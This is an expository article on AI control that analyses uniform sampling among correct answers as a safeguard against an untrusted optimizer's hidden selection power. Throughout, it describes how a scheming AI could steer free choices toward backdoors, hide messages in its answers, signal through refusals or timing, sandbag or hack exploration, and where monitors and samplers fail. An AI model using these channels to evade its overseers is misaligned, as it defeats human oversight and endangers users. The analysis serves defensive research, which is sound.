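# Sampling uniformly among correct solutions to deny an optimizer hidden selection power

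## What can an optimizer gain by choosing among correct answers?

Uniform sampling among correct solutions is a proposed safeguard for getting useful work out of an AI system whose aims nobody can verify. The system, here called the optimizer, may be highly capable and pursue an objective unknown to its overseers. Overseers can check its answers against a specification and reject the wrong ones, but most tasks worth delegating have many correct answers, and the optimizer can still choose among them. The safeguard removes that choice by requiring that every correct answer be equally likely to be returned.

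Suppose a clinic asks for a small web service that stores appointments, lists the free slots for any day and refuses double bookings. The tests check that behaviour and set a limit on response time. A passing program could use a PostgreSQL or MongoDB database, and could read dates with the language's standard library or with a package that a single volunteer maintains. Its code could be in one file or twelve, with functions in any order and variables under any names. The tests don't constrain any of these choices, and forty independent two-way choices are enough to give about a trillion programs. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects the number of valid solutions for open-ended work, such as coding or research advice, to grow exponentially with the length of the request.

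Some of these choices don't affect how the program runs, though a pattern in the variable names can still carry a message to a reader who knows how to decode it. Others matter a great deal. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer*, a post about extracting safe answers from an untrusted system, gave the example of choosing a database. The system plans a medical research project and can make exactly one two-way choice without anyone noticing. It picks MongoDB every time because, in the commenter's account, that product's history of default passwords makes outsiders far more likely to get hold of the system itself. The reviewers see dozens of correct plans that all use MongoDB, each with truthful reasons for preferring it, and the agreement looks like sound engineering.

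### Measuring a choice

For each request, a policy defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. A reward is a number that scores an answer. A pass-or-fail check gives a reward of 1 to every program in the correct set and 0 to the rest, so two policies can earn the same reward and still behave very differently.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's answers are. For probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. KL divergence measures how far a policy's probabilities p are from a reference's probabilities u. It equals Σ p log₂(p/u), which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose only four programs, A to D, pass the clinic's tests.

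| Policy | A | B | C | D | Entropy | KL divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Leaning towards A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

All three policies earn full reward. In each row, the entropy and the distance from uniform in the last two columns add up to 2 bits, the logarithm of the number of correct programs. The distance from uniform is a natural measure of selection power, the influence an optimizer gains by choosing which correct answer to give.

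An optimizer can gain a lot from a small number of bits. If half of a trillion correct programs use MongoDB, a policy that samples evenly from that half is only one bit from uniform, but it always uses MongoDB. A reply to the database scenario objected that this was no ordinary bit, since the optimizer had picked the one feature that mattered. In the post's own scheme, a random constraint cuts the correct set down to a handful of answers, and "one bit" means a choice between two programs that remain. If the correct programs are evenly split between the databases, at least one of the two uses MongoDB three times in four, so the optimizer's choice raises the probability of MongoDB from one half to three quarters. Any claim about bits of selection power has to specify whether it counts distance from uniform or the choice among the remaining programs.

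### The exploitable search problem

Pfau and Irving (2025) named and formalized the problem in *Unexploitable search*. An agent A receives a request x from a set X and returns an output y = A(x) from a set Y. A known reward function R(x, y) scores each pair between 0 and 1. Requests follow some distribution μ, so the agent's average reward is E[R(x, A(x))] for x drawn from μ. No efficient agent will find the best answer to every request, so the benchmark is an agent A* whose average reward is near-optimal.

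An agent that does well by this measure might also try to score highly on a second, secret reward function G. Or it might use its answers as a channel, choosing y so that an accomplice can recover some additional bits z that are independent of the request. Shannon's channel capacity, the largest number of bits per answer that a receiver can reliably recover, measures how well the agent does this. A remedy must block at least one of these behaviors while keeping the average reward within a small margin ε of A*'s. Without the reward condition, an agent that never answered would count as a solution.

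Pfau and Irving care mainly about the secret reward, but nobody can write G down, and the definition of the channel does not mention it. They argue that a limit on the channel roughly implies a limit on the secret reward. For example, if z describes the hidden objective and the answers have the same probabilities whatever z contains, then a system that favors MongoDB and one that favors PostgreSQL produce programs with the same probabilities, so the objective has no influence on the result.

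The implication holds only roughly, because it fails for a fixed habit. An agent that picks MongoDB on every request, whatever z contains, transmits no information in Shannon's sense, because a receiver who knows the policy learns nothing from the answer. Yet the agent's choices still fully serve the hidden objective. A limit on the channel covers this case only if z ranges over all the objectives that training might have given the agent, including the one it actually has. Uniform sampling prevents both messages and standing preferences within the correct set, because it fixes the whole distribution.

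The worry is mostly about objectives that an agent pursues across many queries. Pfau and Irving start from low-stakes settings, where no single failure is catastrophic. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to judge AI output that people cannot assess unaided, typically aims to guarantee that, in such settings, a system does well on average and its occasional failures do limited damage. That is reassuring as long as the failures do not add up. Suppose ten requests yield ten components of one larger system, and an intruder can get in only if all ten share some innocuous feature found in half of the correct programs. If each component is drawn independently and uniformly from the correct programs, all ten have the feature about once in a thousand times (1/2¹⁰). An optimizer can make all ten share it every time, and it needs no memory of earlier sessions, only the same objective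 in each. It can also spread a message across answers. At one bit per answer, 256 answers are enough to smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key.

The problem also arises in high-stakes settings, but Pfau and Irving think a method that could exclude every vulnerability there would probably solve this problem too. They also note an overlap with multi-step reward hacking, in which a system games its reward through a sequence of moves. MONA, a training method for multi-step reward hacking, relies on short-sighted rewards, while Pfau and Irving rely on randomness.

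Exploitable search differs from sandbagging, in which a system deliberately performs worse than it could. One form of sandbagging, exploration hacking, arises during training. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* defines it as an agent's strategic refusal to give its best answer, so that further training will not change its behaviour. A sandbagging system gets less reward than it could, and a training process that finds the better answer can reinforce it. The clinic's MongoDB program, by contrast, already gets full marks, so more training on the same reward gives the system no incentive to move away from it.

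It is disputed whether Pfau and Irving's own illustration fits this description. They imagine a researcher who asks an AI system which experiments to run first. The system gives locally sound advice but systematically leaves out things the researcher has overlooked. A commenter objected that this is just sandbagging, because a judge who can recognise the problem will score advice that mentions the oversight above advice that doesn't. On this view, the central case is an answer that does well on everything anyone can check but also does something subtly harmful, such as adding a security flaw or steering an experiment to the wrong conclusion. Even some of those cases would turn back into exploration hacking if a second system were rewarded for pointing out flaws, but only where people can tell a real flaw from an invented one once they have heard the explanation.

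The reply defending the example gave two conditions under which research sabotage stays distinct from sandbagging. A harmful answer may be easy for a model to find while a convincing explanation of the harm is hard to find, or the harm may build up over several steps that no reviewer can take in together. The commenter did not deny that such cases exist, only that the example as written was one of them. That seems right. The dispute also shows that the boundary between the two problems depends on what the judge can recognise. Whenever overseers get better at recognising harm, some harmful answers stop counting as correct and become cases of sandbagging, which ordinary training can act on. Sampling is a remedy for the harmful answers that still count as correct.

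### A precedent in cryptography

In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of its generators, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The design came from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, and the standard did not explain how the two points were chosen. Almost any other pair would have made a working generator.

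The generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the bits that describe the point sQ and takes its next secret from the point sP. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out that whoever chose the constants P and Q could predict all later output if they knew a number e such that P = eQ. They could take about 32 bytes of output, try out the few missing bits of sQ and multiply the resulting point by e. Since e·sQ = sP, this would give them the generator's next secret.

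Nobody has shown publicly that the agency kept such a number. In September 2013, however, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it from the standard. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorized code in its firewalls, and outside researchers found that someone had replaced the constant Q, which required almost no other changes to the generator.

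Inspecting Q could not have shown whether the designer knew e, because computing e from P and Q is infeasible and a point drawn at random looks just like one built from a known e. Only evidence of how the designer chose Q could have preserved trust. For this reason, cryptographers often derive their constants by a public recipe, for instance from the digits of π. Uniform sampling applies the same idea to an AI system's answers, though a long program has thousands of free choices to account for, compared with a few constants in a standard.

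### Who has proposed sampling, and for what

David Dalrymple came to the idea through formal proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) laid out a programme for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed specifications. Frontier models would help build a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and supply proofs that the probability of harm stays below a set bound, which a trusted checker would verify. Such proofs cover only what the specification mentions, so a malicious system could still write messages into the irrelevant details of an engineering design and correctly prove that the design is safe. Dalrymple proposed fine-tuning the system as a GFlowNet, a kind of network that learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward, so that training would penalise a heavy bias among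 equally good designs. Dalrymple hoped to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025.

By then the programme had changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped looking for a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had handed over the directorship to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026 (ARIA, 2026). Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools for formal modelling and verification. Cybersecurity is the first field of application, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. The lines of work Ammann describes do not include sampling among correct answers. The stated reasons for the change are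 the pace of AI progress and the dimmer prospects for an international agreement on gatekeepers, so the change is a stronger sign that the idea will lack funding than that it is flawed.

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme uses the same mathematics for another purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one kind of high-scoring answer. According to UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a central part of Bengio's agenda is to replace it with reward-proportional sampling, which preserves a range of hypotheses. The aim is a system that tracks its own uncertainty, and denying an optimizer hidden influence would be a by-product. In 2026 the programme emphasises honest prediction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, proposes a "Predictor" that estimates the probability of a natural-language statement given the evidence, and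 whose training never depends on the effects of its own deployed outputs. This narrows the optimizer's freedom in a different way, because a probability has one right value once the prior assumptions and the evidence are fixed. The whole system may still have that freedom, however, because the paper places any agency that a task requires, such as creative thought, in separate code that the Predictor gates. If that code generates several acceptable plans, something must still choose among them.

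Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute want to use uniform sampling for everyday delegated work, especially coding and research advice. They regard GFlowNets as a possible answer but doubt that training can reach the exact optimum. They instead propose a two-player game, and credit Dalrymple with suggesting that a game could control entropy. The institute's May 2025 research agenda lists the problem twice, once as a notion for theorists to formalise and once as a set of methods to test on tasks with a hidden adversarial objective.

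In August 2025, UK AISI's Alignment Project, which invites outside researchers to take up such problems, turned this into more specific questions. It asks for a protocol in which one team attacks proposed solutions and another defends them, and for a simple benchmark that would reveal exploitable-search failures. It also asks whether GFlowNets, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (which rewards randomness of action as well as success), penalties on KL divergence or diversity games can prevent these failures, and whether it would help to train repeatedly against an inspector that is patched after each round. The institute lists all of these as new questions on which it knows of no prior work.

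## What would exactly uniform sampling guarantee?

Take a single request x whose correct set S contains n answers. Suppose a sampler returns each of them with probability 1/n and never returns anything else. Some subset D of S would do harm. The chance that the answer Y falls in D is a sum of |D| equal terms:

P(Y ∈ D) = |D| · (1/n) = |D| / |S|

This fraction is the dangerous share. The optimizer's hidden objective does not appear in the equation, so the risk is the same whether the optimizer wants the clinic's records stolen or has no hidden aim at all. Overseers don't need to be able to tell which answers belong to D, because the equation holds for every subset of S. The guarantee also covers objectives that come in degrees. If a secret reward G scores every answer, the expected score under uniform sampling is the average of G over S, which is what someone who had never heard of G would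 get by picking at random.

A second result concerns information. Let Z stand for anything the optimizer knows or wants and the overseers don't, such as its objective or a password it has seen. Under exactly uniform sampling, the probability of an answer y is 1/n for every value of Z. By Bayes's rule, an observer who sees y should multiply the probability of each value z by

P(y | z, x, S) / P(y | x, S) = (1/n) / (1/n) = 1

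Seeing Y therefore doesn't change what the observer believes about Z. In Shannon's terms, the mutual information between Z and Y, given x and S, is zero bits. The condition "given x and S" matters because if the optimizer wrote the request, or helped write the tests that define S, the request or tests can carry its message even though the draw adds nothing.

Suppose the clinic's correct set holds 2⁴⁰ programs, about 1.1 trillion, and 2²⁰ of them, about a million, contain a backdoor. An optimizer that is free to choose can return a backdoored program every time, while a uniform sampler returns one about once in a million draws. The optimizer could also use the forty free choices to send an accomplice a forty-bit message. The sampler's choices would be random bits, which match any particular forty-bit message about once in 1.1 trillion draws.

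Both results extend to many requests. If the draws are independent, every combination of correct answers is equally likely, so the chance of getting a dangerous combination equals the share of combinations that are dangerous. People can base later requests on earlier answers without the answers revealing anything about Z, because each new draw is still uniform whatever Z is. Ordinary risk still accumulates with each request. If a share δ of the correct answers to each request is dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous answer among k is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ.

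| Dangerous share | Risk per answer, uniform sampler | Risk per answer, optimizer chooses | At least one harmful answer in 100, uniform sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 100% | almost 100% |

Harm that needs several flawed answers is much rarer than harm that needs only one. If 1% of the correct answers to each of 100 requests have a certain flaw, an attack that needs one flawed answer has a 63% chance of working. An attack that needs three has an 8% chance, and one that needs ten has a chance below one in ten million. Uniform sampling therefore helps most against objectives that an agent pursues across many answers.

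### The conditions

The proofs assume that the draw depends on the optimizer only through the request and the correct set. The random bits must therefore come from a source that the optimizer neither chooses nor predicts. Cryptographers have shown that a sender can hide messages in samples without changing their distribution, so overseers can't rely on the answers looking uniform. They need to know how each answer was chosen, as with the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG. The simplest method is for them to number the correct answers and pick one with a physical random number generator. Nobody can list a trillion programs, so practical proposals train a network to compute the probabilities and leave the draw to outside hardware.

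The harmful subset D must also be fixed before the draw. An outside attacker can study the returned program and exploit any weakness they find, rather than rely on one particular backdoor. For that attacker, D contains every program with a weakness they could find, and D may make up a large share of S.

Even exactly uniform sampling leaves the optimizer other ways to act. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that a system can send one bit per question by choosing whether to answer or refuse. The commenter thought that a kilobyte sent this way, over about 8,000 questions, might be enough to take over the world. Simon Fischer, who wrote the post, agreed and added that it could be much worse if the system tricked people into asking many different questions.

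Refusal is most dangerous when the optimizer sees the draw first and people respond to a refusal by drawing again. The optimizer can then reject every answer outside D. If the dangerous share is 1%, it needs a hundred draws on average, and the answer it accepts is always harmful. Overseers can prevent this by making the system commit to answering before the draw and by treating a refusal as a failure, with no second draw. The commenter suggested scrapping any system that refuses and training a replacement, but worried that the replacement might carry on its predecessor's plan. Fischer thought carrying on the plan would require an implausible degree of coordination, since each system would have to predict which questions people could answer with the help of the others, and would expose itself if it guessed wrong.

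Timing is easier to deal with. A system that chooses among 1,024 distinguishable delays can send ten bits with every answer. Overseers can remove that channel by releasing all answers after the same fixed time.

The choice of requests is harder to control, because AI agents often break a project into smaller tasks themselves. An agent could ask for a booking service that must use a particular date package that it knows has a flaw. Every correct answer is then harmful, so drawing uniformly among them gives no protection. For the guarantee to hold, people or a trusted program must write the requests.

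### The best choice against an unknown objective

Game theory also supports uniform sampling. Suppose the overseers choose the probability of returning each correct answer. An adversary who knows these probabilities, but not the draw, then names one answer and wins if it comes up. The adversary will name the most likely answer. Since n probabilities add up to 1, the largest is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only if all are equal. Uniform sampling is therefore the minimax choice, meaning it minimizes the adversary's best chance of winning. With four correct programs, the adversary wins every time if the policy always returns A, half the time if it returns A half the time, and a quarter of the time if it samples uniformly. The argument also works if the adversary names k answers, in which case its best chance of winning is at least k/n.

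This argument treats all correct answers as equally suspect. If overseers knew program D was safe, they should return it every time. Any reliable knowledge about which answers are harmful is a reason to depart from uniform sampling.

The general theory comes from Grünwald and Dawid (2004), *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. In their game, Nature picks a probability distribution from a permitted family and a decision maker picks an act, with a loss that depends on the act and the outcome. They define the entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss a decision maker who knew the distribution could achieve. If the act is a guess, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, this entropy is 1 − p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most likely outcome. In the sampling game, the sampler takes Nature's role and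 the adversary guesses. Maximising entropy then means minimising p_max, which gives the uniform distribution. If the loss is instead −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the guesser gave to the actual outcome x, the entropy is Shannon's, and the uniform distribution again maximises it.

Grünwald and Dawid prove several versions of the link between maximum entropy and worst-case loss. The simplest requires a finite number of outcomes, a bounded loss and a family of distributions that is closed and convex (it contains its limits and all mixtures of its members). Then some distribution in the family has the greatest entropy, and that entropy equals the smallest worst-case loss the decision maker can guarantee. If the number of acts is also finite, some strategy achieves this guarantee. The guessing game on a finite correct set meets all these conditions. The logarithmic loss has no upper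 bound, so they treat it separately.

In one of their examples, Nature picks between two outcomes with equal probability. Every guessing strategy then has the same expected loss, but only guessing each outcome half the time is safe if Nature's probabilities are different. Likewise, if the clinic has only two correct programs and each is equally likely to be the harmful one, always returning the first is as safe as tossing a coin. The coin is better only if something connects the choice to the harm, as a hidden objective does.

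Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they warn that minimax reasoning has problems of its own. A minimax policy is chosen for the worst objective, even when there is good reason to think that objective unlikely. Their game also assumes that Nature's move doesn't depend on the act. The corresponding assumption in the sampling game is that the draw is independent of the adversary's target, which outside randomness provides.

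### Worst-case rewards in reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has a similar interpretation. Its solutions are random because an opponent could exploit a fixed choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove that an agent's expected reward plus its entropy equals its expected reward when an adversary chooses the worst reward function of the form r − log q, where r is the original reward and q is any policy. The adversary does the most damage by setting q equal to the agent's own policy, which gives the smallest bonuses to the actions the agent takes most often.

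If all actions earn the same reward, the best policy against this adversary is uniform. In the paper's two-action example, with rewards of 2 and 1, the best policy takes the higher-reward action about 73% of the time.

The adversary's reward functions can only add uneven bonuses to the original reward, because a probability q is never above 1 and so −log q is never negative. None of them scores any answer lower than the original reward did, whereas a backdoor would.

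The same two researchers returned to the question in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). Its first theorem assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action nonzero probability. A sampler that never returns a wrong answer meets the second condition only if wrong answers are not among its possible actions. The adversary can see the policy before choosing a new reward function, but it cannot lower the reward of any action by too much. Another theorem covers changes in how the environment responds to actions, but it requires training on a deliberately pessimistic version of the reward and gives only a lower bound on performance.

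Eysenbach and Levine also concluded that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it uses. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues disputed this in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022). They replaced entropy with KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, so the rewards the adversary can choose include the unchanged one. The adversary may subtract an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each answer y as long as the average of exp(βΔ(y)) under the reference policy does not exceed 1. β is larger when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is weaker.

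This condition determines how much harm the theorem covers. Suppose the reference is uniform over the correct set, β is 1, and one answer in a million contains a backdoor. The adversary can then subtract at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 points, from the reward of the backdoored answers, however large a bonus it gives the rest. If a correct program scores 1 point and a leak of patient records loses 10,000, that loss is far larger than the theorem covers. The dangerous-share equation has no such limit and gives an expected loss of 0.01 points per program. The theorems about reinforcement learning help explain why training for entropy makes policies robust, but simple counting is a better basis for the safety case for uniform sampling.

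### When harm is common among correct answers

By preventing deliberate choice, uniform sampling reduces the risk by a factor of 1/δ, where δ is the share of correct answers that are harmful. That factor is a million when one correct answer in a million is harmful, but only two when half of them are.

Gwern, the commenter behind the MongoDB example, argued in a comment on *How to safely use an optimizer* that for computer security the share is usually high. There are vastly more ways to build an insecure system than a secure one, and a single omission is enough to make a system insecure. In Gwern's scenario, people ask an optimizer dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer. They read every version, inspect the system's internal reasoning, and find no trace of scheming. The plan works, but no version includes the step of setting passwords on the databases. Within hours, strangers have copied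 the backups, including the model itself. Nobody chose this outcome, since a typical correct plan leaves out the passwords.

Tests of current coding agents support Gwern's point. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described only what the code should do, but hidden tests checked both function and security. Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote secure working code for only 25.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working code for 89.1% of the tasks and secure working code for 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs were insecure.

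Many of these failures were omissions. In one task, an agent had to write a service that imports archives of YAML files, a common format for settings. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 used the standard loading function and passed all 14 functional tests, but it failed all four security tests because that function also executes instructions that an attacker can hide in a file. Agents did best on memory errors, where good code includes the necessary checks anyway, and were secure on 34.3% of those tasks. They did worse when security depended on an unstated rule, succeeding on 18.3% of tasks about who may do what and only 0.7% of tasks about which data a reply may reveal.

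The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs in the benchmark BaxBench. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks. In every family, the newest models wrote more secure code than the oldest, but no family closed the gap between working and secure code.

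These figures don't directly measure the share of correct programs that are dangerous. Wu and colleagues chose tasks with a known mistake to make, and an AI agent does not sample uniformly from all programs that pass the tests. The true share could be higher or lower, and it depends on how one counts programs that differ only in trivial ways. Still, the results make it hard to assume that harmful answers are always rare when the specification covers only function. If 72% of the correct answers to each request were insecure, a uniform sampler would have about a three-in-a-million chance of producing ten secure services in a row.

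Fischer replied to Gwern that getting rid of deliberate sabotage is extremely useful even if accidents remain. People would no longer face an adversary more capable than themselves. They would face only human attackers and their own mistakes, which they have ordinary defences against. For example, they could keep the computer that runs the optimizer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. Gwern answered that people have connected their models to the internet regardless. Fischer accepted that the method doesn't solve this coordination problem, but thought it could help a developer that had enough of a lead to be careful.

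Fischer's case is stronger if overseers combine sampling with better checks, because they can then find common flaws and exclude solutions that have them from the correct set. When Wu and colleagues added just one sentence asking for secure code, the insecure share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs fell from about 72% to 47%. A security test would reject the insecure programs, but only those with flaws that somebody has thought to test for.

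Uniform sampling makes inspection more informative. An optimizer that chooses its answers can behave well on every sample that people examine and still insert a backdoor in the next. With a uniform sampler, the examined samples are representative of the rest. If 1% of the correct answers to a request have a certain flaw, a review of 300 samples has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed answer. A recognisable flaw that is rare enough to escape such a review is therefore unlikely to appear in the answer people use. One commenter imagined a backdoor that works only with a particular implementation, an obscure compiler bug and a hardware fault that depends on exact timing. Fischer thought uniform sampling suited this case because such a backdoor should be very rare among valid programs. Flaws that are common and that reviewers can't recognise remain a problem for both methods.

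Gwern also observed that small deviations from uniform sampling matter more when harmful answers are common among the correct ones. An optimizer that can double the probability of a harmful answer raises it from one in a million to two in a million in one case, but from 50% to 100% if half of the correct answers are harmful. The sampler therefore needs to be much closer to uniform when harmful answers are common.

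### Ambitious goals

For some goals, nearly every correct answer might be dangerous. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues this in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He imagines drawing a random plan, with probabilities that depend on its length, from all the plans that would achieve some superhuman technological feat, such as building a fast-running emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans for very hard goals are more likely to succeed if they also gather resources and eliminate threats. On this view, the danger comes from the task even if the planner isn't malicious, so uniform sampling would return a lethal plan almost every time.

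Some comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* questioned this. One reader did not see why most randomly drawn plans would be lethal if the only condition is that a plan succeeds. Quintin Pope objected that neural networks don't acquire their behaviour by random sampling, and that human plans don't look like random ones either. Pope's second point is reassuring about systems that plan roughly as people do, but less so about a uniform sampler, because training a system to treat all successful plans alike would remove any tendency to prefer plans like those a person would write. If Bensinger is right about random plans, uniform sampling could make an otherwise harmless system more dangerous.

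Fischer assumes the opposite, that an answer is dangerous only if something selected it for a purpose other than the user's, and that such highly optimized answers are rare. Fischer limits this to modest goals and expects a request for 10³⁰ paperclips to go badly however the system samples. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* doubted that harmful plans would be rare among those that could decisively change the world's situation, because most such plans involve technology powerful enough to take over the world. Another commenter thought the method promising for formal mathematical proofs, where a computer can check every step, but added that proofs alone would not change the world decisively.

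## Over which set of answers should sampling be uniform?

The dangerous share is a ratio of two counts, so it depends on what counts as one answer. Suppose only two designs for the clinic's booking service pass the tests, one built on PostgreSQL and one on MongoDB. Programmers could write the PostgreSQL design in a million ways by varying names, spacing and comments. The MongoDB design has more optional details, so they could write it in a billion ways. A sampler that gives every text the same probability picks MongoDB 99.9% of the time. A sampler that first tosses a coin to choose the design, then picks a text, uses MongoDB half the time.

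| Policy | Chance of MongoDB | Entropy over texts | Entropy over designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over texts | 99.9% | 29.90 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Coin toss between designs, then a random text | 50% | 25.91 bits | 1 bit |
| Always MongoDB, with a random text | 100% | 29.90 bits | 0 bits |

The optimizer can't influence either of the first two policies, because a fixed rule determines every probability. But if MongoDB is the harmful design, the risk is 99.9% when sampling is uniform over texts and 50% when it is uniform over designs. The minimax argument also depends on the unit of counting. Uniform sampling over texts is the best defence against an adversary who has to name the exact text, but it fails almost every time against one who only has to name the design.

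Chemists who use GFlowNets to propose molecules have run into this problem. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, trained samplers to build connected networks of six nodes by adding one link at a time. There are 112 such networks, and each earned a reward of 1, so each should have had probability 1/112. But a network with no symmetry has 720 labelled versions, one for each way of numbering its nodes, while a network with a link between every pair of nodes has only one. The standard GFlowNet returned networks in proportion to their number of labelled versions. It estimated the total reward as 26,706 instead of 112, almost exactly the total number of labelled versions (26,704). When the researchers divided each network's reward by its number of labelled versions, all 112 networks became equally likely. In a molecule-building task, the uncorrected sampler used 5,220 copies of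 one symmetrical carbon ring in 5,000 molecules, and the corrected sampler used 1,042.

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) proved the general rule in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. If an object x has reward R(x) and n(x) sequences of steps build it, a sampler that spreads its probability over sequences returns x with probability proportional to n(x)·R(x). Large molecules can then become exponentially more likely than small ones. GFlowNets avoid this by merging all the sequences that end in the same object, but someone has to define when two objects are the same. Graph theory provides an exact definition for networks. When a program is written from left to right, only one sequence produces each text, so a GFlowNet has nothing to merge and treats two texts that express the same design as different objects.

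### Entropy in trivial details

Pfau and Irving point out that a system short of maximum entropy can raise its entropy without becoming any safer, for example by varying the names of its variables. If a program involves 2,000 two-way choices, and a system always picks MongoDB but makes every other choice at random, its entropy is only one bit below the maximum. The system reaches 99.95% of the maximum entropy and keeps full control of the one choice that matters.

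Training that rewards entropy over texts can even favour the worse policy. In the example with two designs, it would favour always picking MongoDB over a fair coin toss, because always picking MongoDB lowers the entropy by only 0.0014 bits compared with uniform sampling over texts, while the coin toss lowers it by about 4 bits.

Developers could instead reward entropy over groups of answers, if they can find groups that reflect the differences that matter. In an online discussion about hidden messages in AI output, Dalrymple listed remedies, from the easiest case to the hardest, that remove irrelevant differences or limit the remaining ones.

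### Unique answers

The easiest case is a task with a provably unique answer, such as finding the smallest prime factor of a number, because the optimizer has no choice of answers in which to hide a message. Overseers can also make the answer unique by asking for the first correct one in dictionary order, but then they need proof that the answer they receive is the first correct one.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) shows how an untrusted prover can supply such a proof. In its main example, the task is to match up the nodes of two networks that are identical except for their labels, and many matchings may work. The prover shows that its matching comes first in a fixed order by showing that no earlier one works, which reduces to showing that certain pairs of networks differ in more than their labels. In the classic test for this, the verifier secretly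 picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can keep answering correctly only if the networks differ. A dishonest prover can make the verifier reject, but has only a small chance of getting a different matching accepted.

This probably won't work for many practical tasks. Scheduling and planning problems are often NP-complete, so a fast method for any one of them would solve a huge family of hard problems. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if any NP-complete problem had such a proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which most complexity theorists think doesn't happen. Proofs with more rounds are possible but require an extremely powerful prover. For easier problems, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) describes protocols in which checking that an answer is the required one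 takes much less time than solving the problem.

If the unique answer is the first correct program in some ordering, any flaw in that program affects every clinic that makes the same request, and an attacker can work out the flaw in advance. Random sampling avoids this problem. The optimizer also must not influence the ordering, or it could put a harmful program first.

### Normal forms

Sometimes correct answers differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the order of items in a list. Dalrymple suggests converting each answer to a normal form, a single representative of its equivalence class (the set of answers that count as the same). Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, give the example of checking whether two lists contain the same numbers by sorting both and comparing the results.

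Software engineers already use normal forms for data. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON, a common text format, so that the same data always produces the same digital signature. Its rules remove the spaces between elements, give each number a single written form and sort the names of fields. The fields of a five-field address record can be ordered in 120 ways, enough to hide almost seven bits, and sorting leaves only one. The rules don't change the order of lists or the contents of text fields, so a system could still hide messages there. Rundgren and colleagues admit that sorted records can be harder for people to read.

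A similar tool for programs could delete comments, standardise spacing and rename variables in order of appearance. That would remove many of the trivial variants in the clinic example, but reviewers would lose the names and comments that help them understand the code.

Differences in logic are much harder to remove. Deciding whether two logical formulas always give the same result is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is likely to exist, and for some other kinds of equivalence no algorithm exists at all. Even when two answers are easy to compare, the normal form may be hard to compute. Fortnow and Grochow illustrate this with a number N that is the product of two large primes. Two numbers count as equivalent if their squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, which is quick to check. But a fast way to compute normal forms could be used to factor N. If x is chosen at random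 and y is its normal form, then (x − y)(x + y) is a multiple of N. At least half the time, neither factor is a multiple of N, and the greatest common divisor of N and x − y is one of the two primes. A fast method for computing normal forms would therefore break encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring.

### Queries instead of text

When normal forms are too hard to compute, Dalrymple would keep the solution inside a closed system and only let users query it, for example by asking for the next action. Users would have to prove that each query gives the same reply for all equivalent solutions.

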